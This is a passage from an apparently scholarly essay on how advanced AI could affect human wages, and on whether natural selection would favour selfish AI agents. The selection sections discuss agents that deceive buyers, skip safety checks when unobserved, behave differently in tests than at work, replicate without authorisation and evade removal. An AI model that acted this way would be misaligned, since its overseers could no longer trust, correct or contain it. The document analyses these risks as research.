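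The table holds technology constant, which exaggerates the fall. At a land share of 5 percent, a 25-fold rise in productivity would restore the wage measured in goods, and growth of 1 percent a year would take about 320 years to achieve that. Growth could be much faster if AI did the research. Restrepo has a version of the model in which productivity then rises in proportion to compute raised to the power 1/β, where β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In the land equation, this would keep wages measured in goods rising as long as 1/β exceeded 0.05. Physical limits on technology would eventually end this growth, but possibly not for a very long time.

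The land wage, the amount of land that a day's work can rent, has hardly begun to fall. Restrepo estimates the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, which adds almost nothing to the human total. If compute grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, it would match all human labour after about 12 years. If AI could do every job by then, each later doubling of N would halve the land wage.

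The economist Trammell reached a more general version of the result in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*. Given full automation, wages reliably fall only if machines are very close substitutes for people and if doubling labour and capital less than doubles output. Under constant returns, people could still be hired even if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity, because the kilowatt-hour may become as valuable as the work it can do.

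Trammell considered constant returns a reasonable approximation near present conditions, since natural resources receive only a small share of income. But growth of 28 orders of magnitude would take the economy very far from them, and over that range even an exponent of 0.05 matters. Barnett commented that he and Trammell had named almost the same conditions, which he found fairly plausible.

Wages could also fall without any shortage of land. In another of Trammell's examples, some machines produce things by themselves, while other equipment helps people work. If the machines that work by themselves improve much faster, investors put their money into them and stop paying for the equipment people use, so human productivity falls.

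### Food

People need land as well as manufactured goods, most obviously to grow food. Barnett described a future in which a huge population of AGIs bids up the price of land until a person can't earn enough to eat. If each person's food requires a fixed area of land, general technical progress doesn't help, and the amount of food a day's work buys halves whenever N doubles.

Technology that grows food on less land would help, but only up to a point. A person eats about 100 watts' worth of food, and the average person's share of the world's farmland and pasture, roughly 0.6 hectares, receives around a million watts of sunlight. Even a perfect conversion of sunlight into food would therefore reduce the land needed per person only about 10,000-fold, and 13 more doublings of N would cancel the gain.

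Growing food would then compete directly with computers for energy. Suppose that energy is the main cost of both, and that replacing a worker takes 10^16 operations a second. The worker can earn enough to eat only while computers perform fewer than 10^14 operations per joule. Once computers are more efficient than that, the energy in the worker's food would do more work in a computer. If replacing the worker takes 10^18 operations a second, the threshold is 100 times higher.

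Cheap AI products do not necessarily raise rents by themselves. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) models people who divide their income between automated goods and other things, including a good in fixed supply such as land. In this model, rent rises only if total spending on automated goods falls. If low prices lead people to buy so much more that they spend more on these goods in total, rent falls. However, the machines in the model use no land, so it leaves out the competition for land that worried Barnett.

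### When investors stop adding machines

The figure of 10^54 is an estimate of what might be physically possible, and investors may stop adding machines much sooner. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, included this decision in their model. Tasks range from simple to complex, and AI masters the simple ones first. Automation can lower wages by crowding workers into fewer tasks, while new capital raises wages by making labour scarce again. They simulated four scenarios without a fixed factor:

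| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise indefinitely, with output growth of about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but an endless supply remains | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

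In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, a worker earns as much as a unit of capital after wages collapse. Trammell objected that the low level at which wages then stagnate is arbitrary, because an equally reasonable setup of the calculation would give a different one. The scenarios are therefore a better guide to the order of events than to the final wage.

Korinek and Suh then added a fixed factor with a 10 percent share of income to the business-as-usual scenario. Wages now peaked after about 10 years, and labour lost its scarcity after 25, although an endless supply of human tasks remained. The fixed factor makes each further unit of capital less productive, so in the end capital grows too slowly to offset automation. Wages settle at

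wage = return on capital = ρ + δ

where ρ is the return that savers demand for waiting and δ is depreciation. Hanson's wage rule has almost the same form: a worker earns what it costs to pay interest and depreciation on an equivalent machine. Korinek and Suh set ρ at 4 percent and δ at 10 percent. At those values, a $10,000 machine that replaces one worker would set the wage at $1,400 a year. That is $27 a week, almost exactly the extreme poverty line. A $100,000 machine would keep the wage at about $270 a week.

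Investors stop adding machines once a machine earns only its own cost, so wages don't keep falling as N approaches 10^54, which changes what the land calculation implies. Land limits the number of machines, and the cost of a machine determines the wage. Whether that wage can feed a person again depends on engineering and the price of food.

Two papers from 2026 also make the outcome conditional. In *Data-Driven Automation*, wages eventually stagnate if tasks strongly complement each other, because crowding workers into fewer tasks lowers wages by exactly as much as higher productivity raises them. If tasks can replace one another more easily, automation can leave some of them to humans, and wages keep growing. According to *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, labour income can survive even as automation becomes nearly complete, if capital grows fast enough or technology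 makes the remaining human work productive enough.

Reaching the final state could take a long time. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do. It found that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. AI prices have recently fallen much faster than that, but those prices don't include the cost of fitting AI into a business.

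### What comparative advantage guarantees

Many economists expect comparative advantage to protect human workers. Under this principle, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in the work for which it gives up the least other output.

Suppose a computer can write 100 reports or teach 10 lessons in a day, while a person can write one report or teach one lesson. In the time it takes to teach a lesson, the computer could write ten reports but the person could write only one, so the person should teach. Each lesson the person teaches frees a tenth of a computer-day. If a computer-day costs $20, nobody will pay the person more than $2 for a day's teaching, which is less than the World Bank's poverty line of $3 a day. If a computer-day costs $2,000, the person can earn up to $200.

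The theorem of comparative advantage guarantees that a person who trades does at least as well as they would by living on their own output, but someone with no land or tools might produce nothing alone. Barnett concluded that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. The theorem doesn't guarantee enough jobs either, which *On comparative advantage and AGI* illustrates with the decline of horses.

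The theorem also does not imply that computers will leave some essential work entirely to people. Restrepo noted that when one trading partner is much larger than the other, the larger one may produce both goods, and its costs then set the prices. In his model, the AI economy is the larger partner.

The economist Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argued more narrowly that people will have good jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. In the example above, such a limit would keep the price of a computer-day near $2,000.

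In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Steve Newman replied that farmland could become a solar farm and the electricity that now lights homes could power the construction of chip factories. A shortage of compute won't last if investors can profitably turn the resources people live on into more compute. A legal limit could last longer, but only if no rival power gained by ignoring it, which brings us back to the fifth premise of the original argument.

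In *What About The Horses?*, Tabarrok (2025) objected to treating AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Perfect substitution requires one AI to replace the same number of workers in every task, but an AI might be worth 1,000 software engineers and only two economists. Even workers with and without degrees are imperfect substitutes for each other. More AI should therefore raise how much people can produce, as people and AI specialise. Horses had no such advantage, because engines outperformed them by a similar factor at everything they did.

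However, α also differs between tasks in Restrepo's model, and wages there still stop rising with compute once computers do some of every essential task. Uneven abilities raise the final wage because they let people choose the work in which they save the most compute. Tabarrok's argument is more convincing for the period before wages level off, especially if technology advances quickly. The worst case he described was fairly expensive robots with merely human intelligence, which would replace many workers without adding much to technical progress.

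### Work that only humans can do

Some buyers may want a human to do the work. Thompson and colleagues gave the example of athletes, since people value human struggle and achievement in sport. Korinek and Suh discussed priests, judges and lawmakers, whose work society might keep for humans even when machines could do it. Benzell's example was the *pidyon haben*, a Jewish ceremony in which parents redeem a firstborn son by paying five silver coins to a member of the priestly family. Fradkin could imagine a virtual priest collecting the payment, but Benzell replied that a human rabbi would decide whether that counted.

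Restrepo thought that enough compute could make up for the lack of a human touch. He imagined an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is available at any hour, and doubted that many people would insist on a human. Korinek and Suh described two ways jobs reserved for humans could disappear. People might find it indefensible to keep human judges if AI judges were clearly fairer, and they might become unable to tell a robot priest from a human one.

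Hanson considered a variant of his growth model in which human-only services keep 5 percent of total income. The wage is then

wage = 0.05 · Y / H

where H is the amount of human labour, and it rises with output. The economy doubles every 27 months, compared with 18 months when machines can do everything. Because the human share falls from 25 percent to 5, wages would drop by four fifths if the change came overnight. Growth would make up the loss in five to six years.

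A constant share would protect wages measured in land too. If landowners also receive a constant 5 percent of income, human workers together could rent all the land, however large N becomes. If the workers' share were only 0.05 percent, they could still rent a hundredth of it. A small amount of human-only work can therefore prevent the 10^28-fold fall, but only if spending on it keeps pace with total income.

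That condition is hard to meet. The price of a *pidyon haben* is a fixed weight of silver, and a family can have only one firstborn son. The ceremony's share of a growing economy therefore shrinks toward zero unless silver becomes extremely valuable, which makes it supplementary work in Restrepo's terms. Care and entertainment might do better. Tabarrok observed that people have spent their gains from Google on restaurants and health care rather than on Google. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that rising incomes shift demand toward health care, entertainment and education. But until recently only people could provide most of these services, so past spending can't show whether buyers wanted a human or just the service.

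Governments could also reserve work for humans by law. Korinek and Suh calculated which rate of automation makes wages grow fastest. In their 20-year scenario, the government starts holding automation back in year 14, and wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The loss of output is small at first but eventually reaches almost everything that full automation would have produced. A country that did this alone would end up with a tiny economy compared with rivals that automated fully.

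In Hanson's account, the outcome depends on whether the owners of capital place a special value on services that only humans can provide. Those owners may not always be human, and Fradkin pointed out that AIs might care more than people do about goals such as exploring space. If AI agents came to control most income and had no use for human services, only spending by humans would support human wages.

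## Whether natural selection applies to AI agents

The wage models do not depend on evolution, but the third premise of the original argument does. According to that premise, agents that hold back from copying themselves are gradually outnumbered. This is a claim about selection, the change in a population that occurs because some variants spread faster than others and pass on their traits.

### Lewontin's three conditions

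In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for a population to evolve by natural selection. Its members must differ from one another (variation), later members must resemble the earlier ones they derive from (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires DNA, so researchers have also applied them to languages, scientific theories and commercial products.

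In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the theory of natural selection to AI agents. He expected many different AIs rather than a single dominant one, because armies, companies and private users want different things and will customise their agents. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another might tell its agent not to get caught.

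Retention is easy for software because a developer can copy an agent or build the next version from the last one. Agents can also imitate each other. Even a model trained from scratch usually inherits the architecture, data and training methods that worked for earlier models.

Useful agents are fitter because people adopt them more widely, which is mostly a good thing. But an agent could also spread because it only appears useful, or because it is hard to switch off. If two agents are otherwise equal, an owner is more likely to shut down the one that is easy to remove than the one that daily operations depend on, even if neither agent wants to survive. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends.

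Hendrycks concluded that selection among AIs is certain to occur and that only its strength is in doubt. Selection is stronger when there are many different agents, when they adapt quickly and when their makers compete hard. He thought strong selection was plausible and that it would favour agents that deceive people and seek power.

### Variation among exact copies

Cells copy DNA with few errors, at most about one per ten billion letters in animals and plants, but those errors produce new variants on which natural selection can act. A computer can remove nearly all copying errors by comparing a short fingerprint of each copy with that of the original and discarding any copy that doesn't match. With a 256-bit fingerprint, a randomly damaged copy would pass about once in 10^77 attempts.

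Bostrom pointed out that exact copying and error correction can stop random mutation but leave other sources of variation. Copies learn different things once they are running. Someone can combine modules from several agents, for example by giving one agent's memory system to another. The agents may also differ from the start, and selection can act on those differences without any mutation. If those initial differences are the only variation, selection ends when one of the original types has replaced the rest.

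### The Price equation

Hendrycks cites an equation by the geneticist George Price as the formal basis for Lewontin's conditions. It describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, in this example the share of occasions on which an agent obeys its rules when breaking them would help it finish a task. The average of z over the population is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average. w is the number of successors each agent leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of the two, which is positive if more obedient agents leave more successors and negative if they leave fewer. Δz is the difference in z between an agent's successors and the agent, and E is the average over all agents.

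The first term measures selection. The second measures changes that happen during copying, such as retraining.

Suppose a population contains equal numbers of three types of agent:

| Type | Obedience (z) | Successors (w) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 0.8 | 2 |
| Lax | 0.6 | 3 |

Average obedience (z̄) is 0.8, and the average number of successors per agent (w̄) is 2. The covariance is the average of w times z, 1.467, minus the product of the two averages, 1.6, which equals −0.133. Dividing by w̄ gives −0.067. If the copies are exact, the second term is zero and average obedience falls from 0.80 to 0.73 in one generation.

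Now suppose the developers retrain every new copy, closing half the gap between its obedience and 1.0. The second term becomes +0.133, so average obedience rises to 0.87 even though lax agents still leave the most successors. Closing a quarter of the gap would exactly cancel the effect of selection.

Customers could also reverse the sign of the first term by preferring obedient agents. If strict agents left three successors and lax ones left one, average obedience would rise to 0.87 without any retraining. Lewontin's conditions are met in all of these cases, so we can't use them to predict whether agents will become more or less obedient.

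### Dogs, airlines and AI

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich made a similar objection without the mathematics. They accepted that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argued that Hendrycks's prediction of selfish agents depends on the narrower idea of blind selection. In the wild, an instinct to preserve itself and gather resources gives an animal more descendants in almost any environment. When breeders decide which animals reproduce, the result depends on what the breeders want.

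Dog breeding involves variation, heredity and unequal reproduction, yet it has made many dogs meek and obedient rather than selfish. People bred them for these traits, and usually kill a dog that attacks someone or prevent it from breeding. People also bred some dogs to fight, which confirms that the breeder's wishes determine which traits are selected.

Boudry and Friederich count an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats qualify only in part, since most choose their own mates. AI systems so far count as domesticated by this standard, because people decide which models to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making varied copies of itself that competed in the wild. Boudry (2025) observed in *The Selfish Machine* that when a chatbot behaves dangerously, its developer hurries to remove the behaviour.

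Hendrycks had anticipated part of this reply. He argued that developers mostly choose whatever keeps them competitive, so it makes little difference whether we call their choices artificial or natural selection. Boudry and Friederich answered that competition can reward safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care about crashes and governments regulate the industry. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would lower its standards.

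Boudry and Friederich acknowledged that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI could do harm in too many ways to list. Engineers also don't fully understand how AI models work. Early plant breeders knew nothing about genes either, and some of their potatoes turned out poisonous. Boudry and Friederich argued that such ignorance makes accidents more likely but doesn't give selfish agents an advantage.

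Their conclusion is conditional, and they agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for resources over many generations. Even a domesticated AI can be dangerous, since an army might breed one to kill.

### Traits that buyers cannot see

Someone who hires an AI agent sees the price, the finished work and perhaps some test scores, but may never learn how the agent did the job, whereas airline passengers find out about crashes. Hendrycks gave the example of Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software reduced emissions during official tests and allowed more pollution on the road. He also noted that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when they expect to be caught.

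Customers can only select for what they observe. If the strict, moderate and lax agents all look equally obedient, a preference for obedience has no effect on the covariance. If the lax agent finishes more work because it breaks rules, it will still leave the most successors.

Boudry and Friederich thought the argument from deception risked being circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish. This is a good objection to stories about an AI that pretends to be tame in order to survive. But training that rewards speed may lead an agent to skip safety checks whenever nobody is looking, even if the agent has no concern for its own survival. Such an agent will spread if customers pay for speed and don't notice the missing checks.

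They also objected that such a trait would have to grow over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry wrote that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. This retraining is the second term in the Price equation, and it can outweigh selection as long as developers detect the problem.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argued in *Reply to Boudry* (2026) that breeders of complex AI systems can judge only outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to test for. For example, an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks has only about a one-in-ten chance of failing at all in 1,000 tests. If its copies then perform a million tasks a day, they will fail about 100 times a day. Published test results could help buyers avoid the worst agents, but only if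 the agents behave in tests as they do at work.

Breeders may also want different things. In an earlier paper that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues noted that anyone can modify a model whose weights are public, and that online platforms may favour agents that hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry compared this to medieval farming, in which thousands of growers bred crops in different directions. He thought this variety made one selfish type less likely to take over. That seems right for traits on which users disagree. But nearly all buyers want low prices and fast work, so their differences offer little protection against a hidden trait that makes agents cheaper or faster.

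### When AI agents choose their successors

Humans could lose control of AI reproduction by letting AI systems design the next generation. Boudry and Friederich replied that selection still wouldn't be blind, because advanced AIs would plan their own evolution, probably with more control than humans have ever had over human evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, also expects AI to improve by design and to inherit acquired traits without waiting for useful mutations. But Steels found the possible speed of this process alarming.

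Even if each AI plans its successors, different lineages of AIs still compete. Suppose one AI designs successors that copy themselves freely, and another designs successors that copy themselves rarely. The first will have more descendants, even though both planned ahead. Foresight prevents selection only if one AI, or a group that keeps its agreements, controls reproduction in the whole population, and that AI or group would be a singleton or close to one.

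Some AI systems already help produce their successors. The Darwin Gödel Machine picks a coding agent from an archive, uses a language model to write a modified version, and tests the result. Agents that do well on coding benchmarks produce more offspring. Boudry counts this as domestication because humans chose the benchmarks.

Müller and colleagues regard it as a step toward what they call an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment. The abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* contrasts this with a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction. Researchers have produced ecosystem-style selection inside closed simulations. In one, Tierra, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites and evolutionary arms races appeared, although no human was selecting for them.

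AI agents might also escape human control. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems replicated without being explicitly told to, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. The researchers don't attribute these abilities to evolution, but think the abilities could start it. Imperfect attempts to remove escaped agents would then favour those best at evading removal, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

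Boudry agrees that some AI will probably escape and that removing every copy would be very hard. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AIs helping the defenders. This comparison is reassuring about human survival, but it also implies a lasting population of agents outside human control that would remain subject to selection. Rana and Singh (2026) argued in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when a system has become able to evolve.

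### Firms and states that use AI

Selection can also act on the organisations that use AI agents. A company that lets its agents make more decisions may take customers from a cautious rival. Its methods then spread as it grows and as other companies imitate it, even if every agent is obedient.

Hendrycks described a harsher version of this pressure in war. Leaders who estimate a 10 percent chance of losing control of autonomous weapons may accept that risk if they are certain they would lose a war in which only the enemy uses such weapons. Boudry replied that even hostile states want AI that follows orders, since a weapon that turns on its owner is useless. But weapons that follow orders can still help an aggressive state expand. Selection between states is one of the main reasons people give for wanting a singleton.

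Boudry and Friederich observed that companies borrow ideas from each other far more than most animals exchange genes, so their lines of descent become tangled. They saw this as a reason to doubt that natural selection describes technology well. But borrowing can make a profitable practice spread faster, because companies can copy it from a rival instead of being replaced by that rival.

The obedience of AI agents matters less for human wages than the choices of their owners. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of the mass of all mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Cattle are docile, and they are numerous because farmers benefit from raising more. Similarly, a perfectly obedient AI worker lowers wages as much as a selfish one if its owner copies it whenever that is profitable.

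The third premise can therefore be true of domesticated AI, but only if owners differ in how much of their income they spend on more copies and keep those habits long enough for the difference to accumulate. Owners are people or institutions whose habits can change, so retention may be the least likely of Lewontin's conditions to hold here. Heirs may prefer to spend the money on other things, and governments can tax it.

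### Simulations of competing agents

Two simulations have tested parts of the argument. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) modelled a social network in which humans and AIs exchange messages and influence each other's beliefs, and their strategies for writing messages evolve. When the AIs could send messages faster, evolved faster and had more influence on the recommendation algorithm, they received 80 to 95 percent of all views.

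In the model, AIs designed to spread propaganda typically persuaded half of the humans to adopt extreme beliefs, and up to 85 percent when agents trusted only a few channels. A penalty for messages that conflicted with an agent's beliefs reduced the propaganda's effect by at most 8 percent. The model includes selection but assumes the AIs' advantages, so it shows what those advantages could lead to but doesn't establish whether real AIs will have them.

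Competition for paid work bears more directly on wages. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulates a gig market called AI-Work. In each round, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills. Clients can't observe skill. They choose agents by price and by a public reputation based on past work, giving somewhat more weight to reputation.

In the main comparison, eight language models competed against one another and two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. Each round offered 16 jobs, and each agent could take up to three. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, an average of 15.0 percent over ten runs, with bids that averaged 55 percent of the client's budget. Llama 4 Maverick came last with 3.7 percent, behind both fixed strategies. Existing models therefore vary in ways that affect how much work they win, at least in a simulation.

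The agents' market shares also differed when they all used the same model. In 25 markets with 16 agents each, all running GPT-5, some agents had instructions to assess their own skills, study their rivals and plan ahead. They won 14.3 percent of the market, compared with 9.7 and 9.3 percent for agents with two standard kinds of prompt. Error correction would not remove this difference, because only the instructions vary. An owner can copy successful instructions as easily as the model.

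Some agents in AI-Work win more jobs than others, but the population doesn't evolve because the winners don't leave more copies. The Price equation implies that if each of the ten competitors had left successors in proportion to its market share, and the successors had bid in the same way, the average winning bid would have fallen from roughly 78 to 76 percent of the budget in one generation. Selection for low prices would have been weak, partly because clients also cared about reputation and some of the more expensive agents did well.

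Market rules had a larger effect. When agents could see the previous round's winning prices, they undercut each other, and winning bids late in the simulation averaged 61 percent of the budget instead of 71 percent. Paying agents according to the quality of their work raised the clients' average benefit from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale. Chiu and colleagues found that both effects went in the same direction when they changed how clients scored bids, how reputations formed and how agents learned.

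Success was also spread more evenly when the market had more types of work. In a separate test with 100 agents that acted at random, the Gini coefficient was 0.70 with one type of skill and 0.24 with 64, where 0 means all agents do equally well and 1 means one agent gets everything. The coefficient fell because agents could build reputations in different specialities. Whoever sets a market's rules can thus influence which agents succeed in it, much as a breeder does, but only among agents that have to use that market.

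## What selection among copies favours, and how fast

Suppose again that the contract lawyer in Hanson's example won't agree to a copy that earns less than, say, $10 an hour. If every upload had such a minimum, wages would stop falling there, even if a copy could survive on $1. Hanson called this a values limit. The subsistence limit is lower. It is the point where any further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output so much that the worker couldn't pay for even the lower standard. With today's values, wages would stop at the values limit, since few productive people would agree to live at subsistence. Anyone who predicts subsistence wages therefore has to explain why such restraint can't last. Selection would explain it if the agents that accept less, or copy themselves more, come to outnumber the rest.

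AI agents may have no such minimum, but their owners can still spend their profits instead of buying hardware, or invest only when returns are high. The outcome for AI therefore depends mostly on which saving habits spread.

### Why exact copies should be patient

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, modelled a population that grows until resources limit it and in which parents pass their preferences on to their children. In equilibrium, only the preferences with the greatest biological fitness remain, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain. People who would keep their families small to live better have disappeared.

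The survivors also save a lot. They follow the golden rule of saving, which gives the highest level of consumption that every generation can sustain, and they act as if each future generation mattered as much as their own. A lineage that saves less leaves its descendants too little capital, while one that saves more has less left to live on after maintaining its capital. *Natural selection and saving* (Collins 2013) notes that people in rich Western countries save far less than the golden rule requires.

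Sexual reproduction may explain part of the difference. The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), assumed that human preferences are in evolutionary equilibrium, so that no mutation affecting patience could spread. He considered a mother who can either consume something now or invest it for her daughter, who will receive the return one generation later, at the age her mother is now. The daughter shares only half of her mother's genes, so the investment must double in value to be worth making. This gives a long-term interest rate of

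i = ln(2) / T + p

where T is the length of a generation and p is the long-run rate of population growth. With a generation of 28.9 years, as in Taiwan in 1906, and no population growth, the interest rate is 2.4 percent a year. Rogers considered this close to the real rate.

An exact copy is identical to its original, so the first term disappears and i equals p. Hansson and Stuart had assumed identical parents and offspring, which Rogers called unrealistic. It is for humans, but the assumption describes software well. While copies multiply quickly, p is high and even a patient lineage wants a high return, because a fixed sum buys a shrinking share of the future population. When hardware limits stop the growth, p falls to zero and the lineage will accept any positive return.

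In Korinek and Suh's model, a $10,000 machine sets the wage floor at $1,400 a year, just above the extreme poverty line. Selection for patience would lower this floor by reducing the 4 percent return that savers demand. If that return fell to zero, the floor would be $1,000 a year, which is below the line. Selection for patience could not lower it further, because machines would still wear out.

Economists have since found mistakes in Rogers's calculation. Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, observed that a 20-year-old mother can save for a newborn who will reach her current age in 20 years, while a 30-year-old can save for one who will reach hers in 30. If both investments must double, they need yearly returns of about 3.5 and 2.3 percent. No single interest rate matches both, so they concluded that Rogers's 2 percent doesn't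 follow. But their own example also includes the factor of two for relatedness, so the contrast between children and exact copies still holds.

Ageing makes people impatient too. Rogers estimated that a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit to her survival about half as much if it arrives when she is 40. A reader of Hanson's blog post *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe* argued that ageing explains most human impatience, since people would otherwise invest in their own future selves rather than in their children. Uploads would not age biologically, but Hanson thought they might lose the ability to learn after a few hundred or thousand years of experience.

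Some impatience would remain because some risks threaten all copies at once. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2009) showed that selection favours a higher discount rate when survival risks are shared than when they are separate for each individual. Growiec and Prettner (2025) found that having offspring can partly or fully protect a lineage against an individual's death, but not against extinction. Even a large family of copies could be vulnerable if all its members ran the same software, since one flaw might disable them all.

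Selection also works against lineages that take large gambles. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson summarised work by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley on which investors survive when reproduction is asexual. The survivors are very patient, hold accurate beliefs, and value wealth in proportion to its logarithm, which makes them careful about large losses. For example, if a bet doubles the stake with 60 percent probability and otherwise loses it, staking everything each round gives the highest average wealth, but only about 0.6 percent of the lineages that do so have any money left after ten rounds. A lineage that stakes a fifth of its wealth each time typically grows by 2 percent a round. In a follow-up message, *Re: Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson said he thought the same analysis held whether agents clone themselves or design their offspring, which would cover AI systems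 that build their successors.

### Copy-shy and reckless lineages

An upload can buy its offspring directly. Hanson therefore expected selection to favour the lineage that earns the highest long-run return on all its spending, including copies, training and rest. Uploads who are too reluctant to copy themselves end up with a smaller share of wealth and population. Those who make copies because they like having many become more numerous at first, but they too lose out in the end.

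Suppose three lineages start with $1 million each and that well-chosen copies return 10 percent a year. A shy lineage spends half its return on comforts, so its wealth grows by 5 percent a year. A productive one reinvests everything. A reckless one makes so many unprofitable copies that it loses 10 percent of its wealth every year. After 20 years, the shy lineage has $2.7 million, the productive one has $6.7 million, and the reckless one has about $120,000 and can no longer afford most of its copies.

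Hanson expected selection to eliminate "frills", meaning consumption that doesn't raise productivity enough to cover its cost. Selection would therefore not make uploads as poor as possible. For example, a worker who rests for 10 percent of working time and gets 15 percent more done in each remaining hour produces 3.5 percent more in total, so the habit would spread. If the rest raised hourly output by only 5 percent, total output would fall by 5.5 percent and the habit would die out.

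Lenders would speed up selection, which otherwise happens only as unprofitable lineages run out of money. They could seek out the few capable people with the most extreme and flexible values, who are the most likely to repay. Hanson expected the uploads willing to work for the least pay to dominate quickly. Further change would then depend on how fast people's values shift with age or adapt to hardship. He feared that someone might also try to change uploads' values with simulated drugs or even torture, restarting from the same saved mind after each attempt, but he suspected that humans already vary enough to make this unnecessary.

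Attitudes to death would change as well. Suppose a copy has a small chance of earning a fortune and will otherwise run out of money and lose its hardware. An upload who regards losing the hardware as death will refuse to make the copy. Another might consider it little worse than forgetting a drunken party, and Hanson expected selection to favour uploads who take that view. The desire for children might be the hardest to change, even though raising a child would nearly always be a worse investment than copying an adult.

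The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in June 2016, objected that *The Age of Em* ignores much of this selection. The book often predicts ems' behaviour from typical human behaviour, but it also says employers will copy only a tiny, hand-picked group of humans. Caplan asked why they wouldn't choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, much of the book's description of em society would be wrong.

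The objection strengthens Hanson's case about wages, because docile workers would accept less pay. But it also changes who benefits. The lineages in Hanson's 1994 essay reinvest their own earnings, whereas a docile worker may let an employer decide whether to reinvest them. The number of copies then depends on how much the employer saves, as it does with AI agents.

### How quickly one type replaces another

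Suppose that two types of agent grow at steady rates r1 and r2. The odds of the faster type, meaning its share of the population divided by the other type's share, change as follows:

x / (1 − x) = x0 / (1 − x0) · e^((r1 − r2)t)

Here x0 is the faster type's share at the start and x is its share after t years. Only the difference between the growth rates matters. A type that starts at 1 percent has odds of 1 to 99, so it reaches half the population when the exponential term equals 99. With an advantage of 5 percentage points a year, this takes ln(99) / 0.05, or about 92 years. With an advantage of 100 points, it takes less than five years.

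| Starting share | 1-point advantage | 5-point advantage | 100-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 years | 92 years | 4.6 years |
| 1 in a million | 1,380 years | 276 years | 14 years |
| 1 in a billion | 2,070 years | 414 years | 21 years |

Differences in fertility can make one human population grow faster than another by as much as 5 percentage points a year. The Hutterites, with nine children per woman, would have that advantage over a population averaging two if all the children survived and a generation lasted 30 years, since they would multiply 4.5 times as much in each generation.

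Bostrom uses the Hutterites to argue that human nature is out of evolutionary equilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. People evolved desires for sex and for raising children, which led to large families until contraception became available. Given enough time in present conditions, humans might evolve a direct desire for offspring or an instinctive aversion to birth control. Religious and cultural customs might have the same effect sooner. Bostrom cites a study in which Catholic women had about 20 percent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, while university-educated women had 35 percent lower fitness than women with less than seven years of schooling.

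One fleet of AI agents can currently outgrow another by 100 percentage points a year. The world's capacity to run AI agents has recently grown 4.6-fold a year, a continuous rate of about 153 percent. An owner whose fleet grew at that rate would have grown 153 points faster than one whose fleet stayed the same size. Such a large advantage can't last, because once the total amount of hardware stops growing, an owner can expand only by acquiring hardware from others, who may refuse to sell.

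The table also assumes that descendants keep the habits that made their lineage grow. Suppose instead that a fraction m of the faster type loses those habits each year and joins the slower type. The faster type's share then settles at

1 − m / (r1 − r2)

If the faster type starts out rare, with a 5-point advantage and a yearly loss of 2 percent, it never exceeds 60 percent of the population. If the loss is 5 percent or more, it dwindles away.

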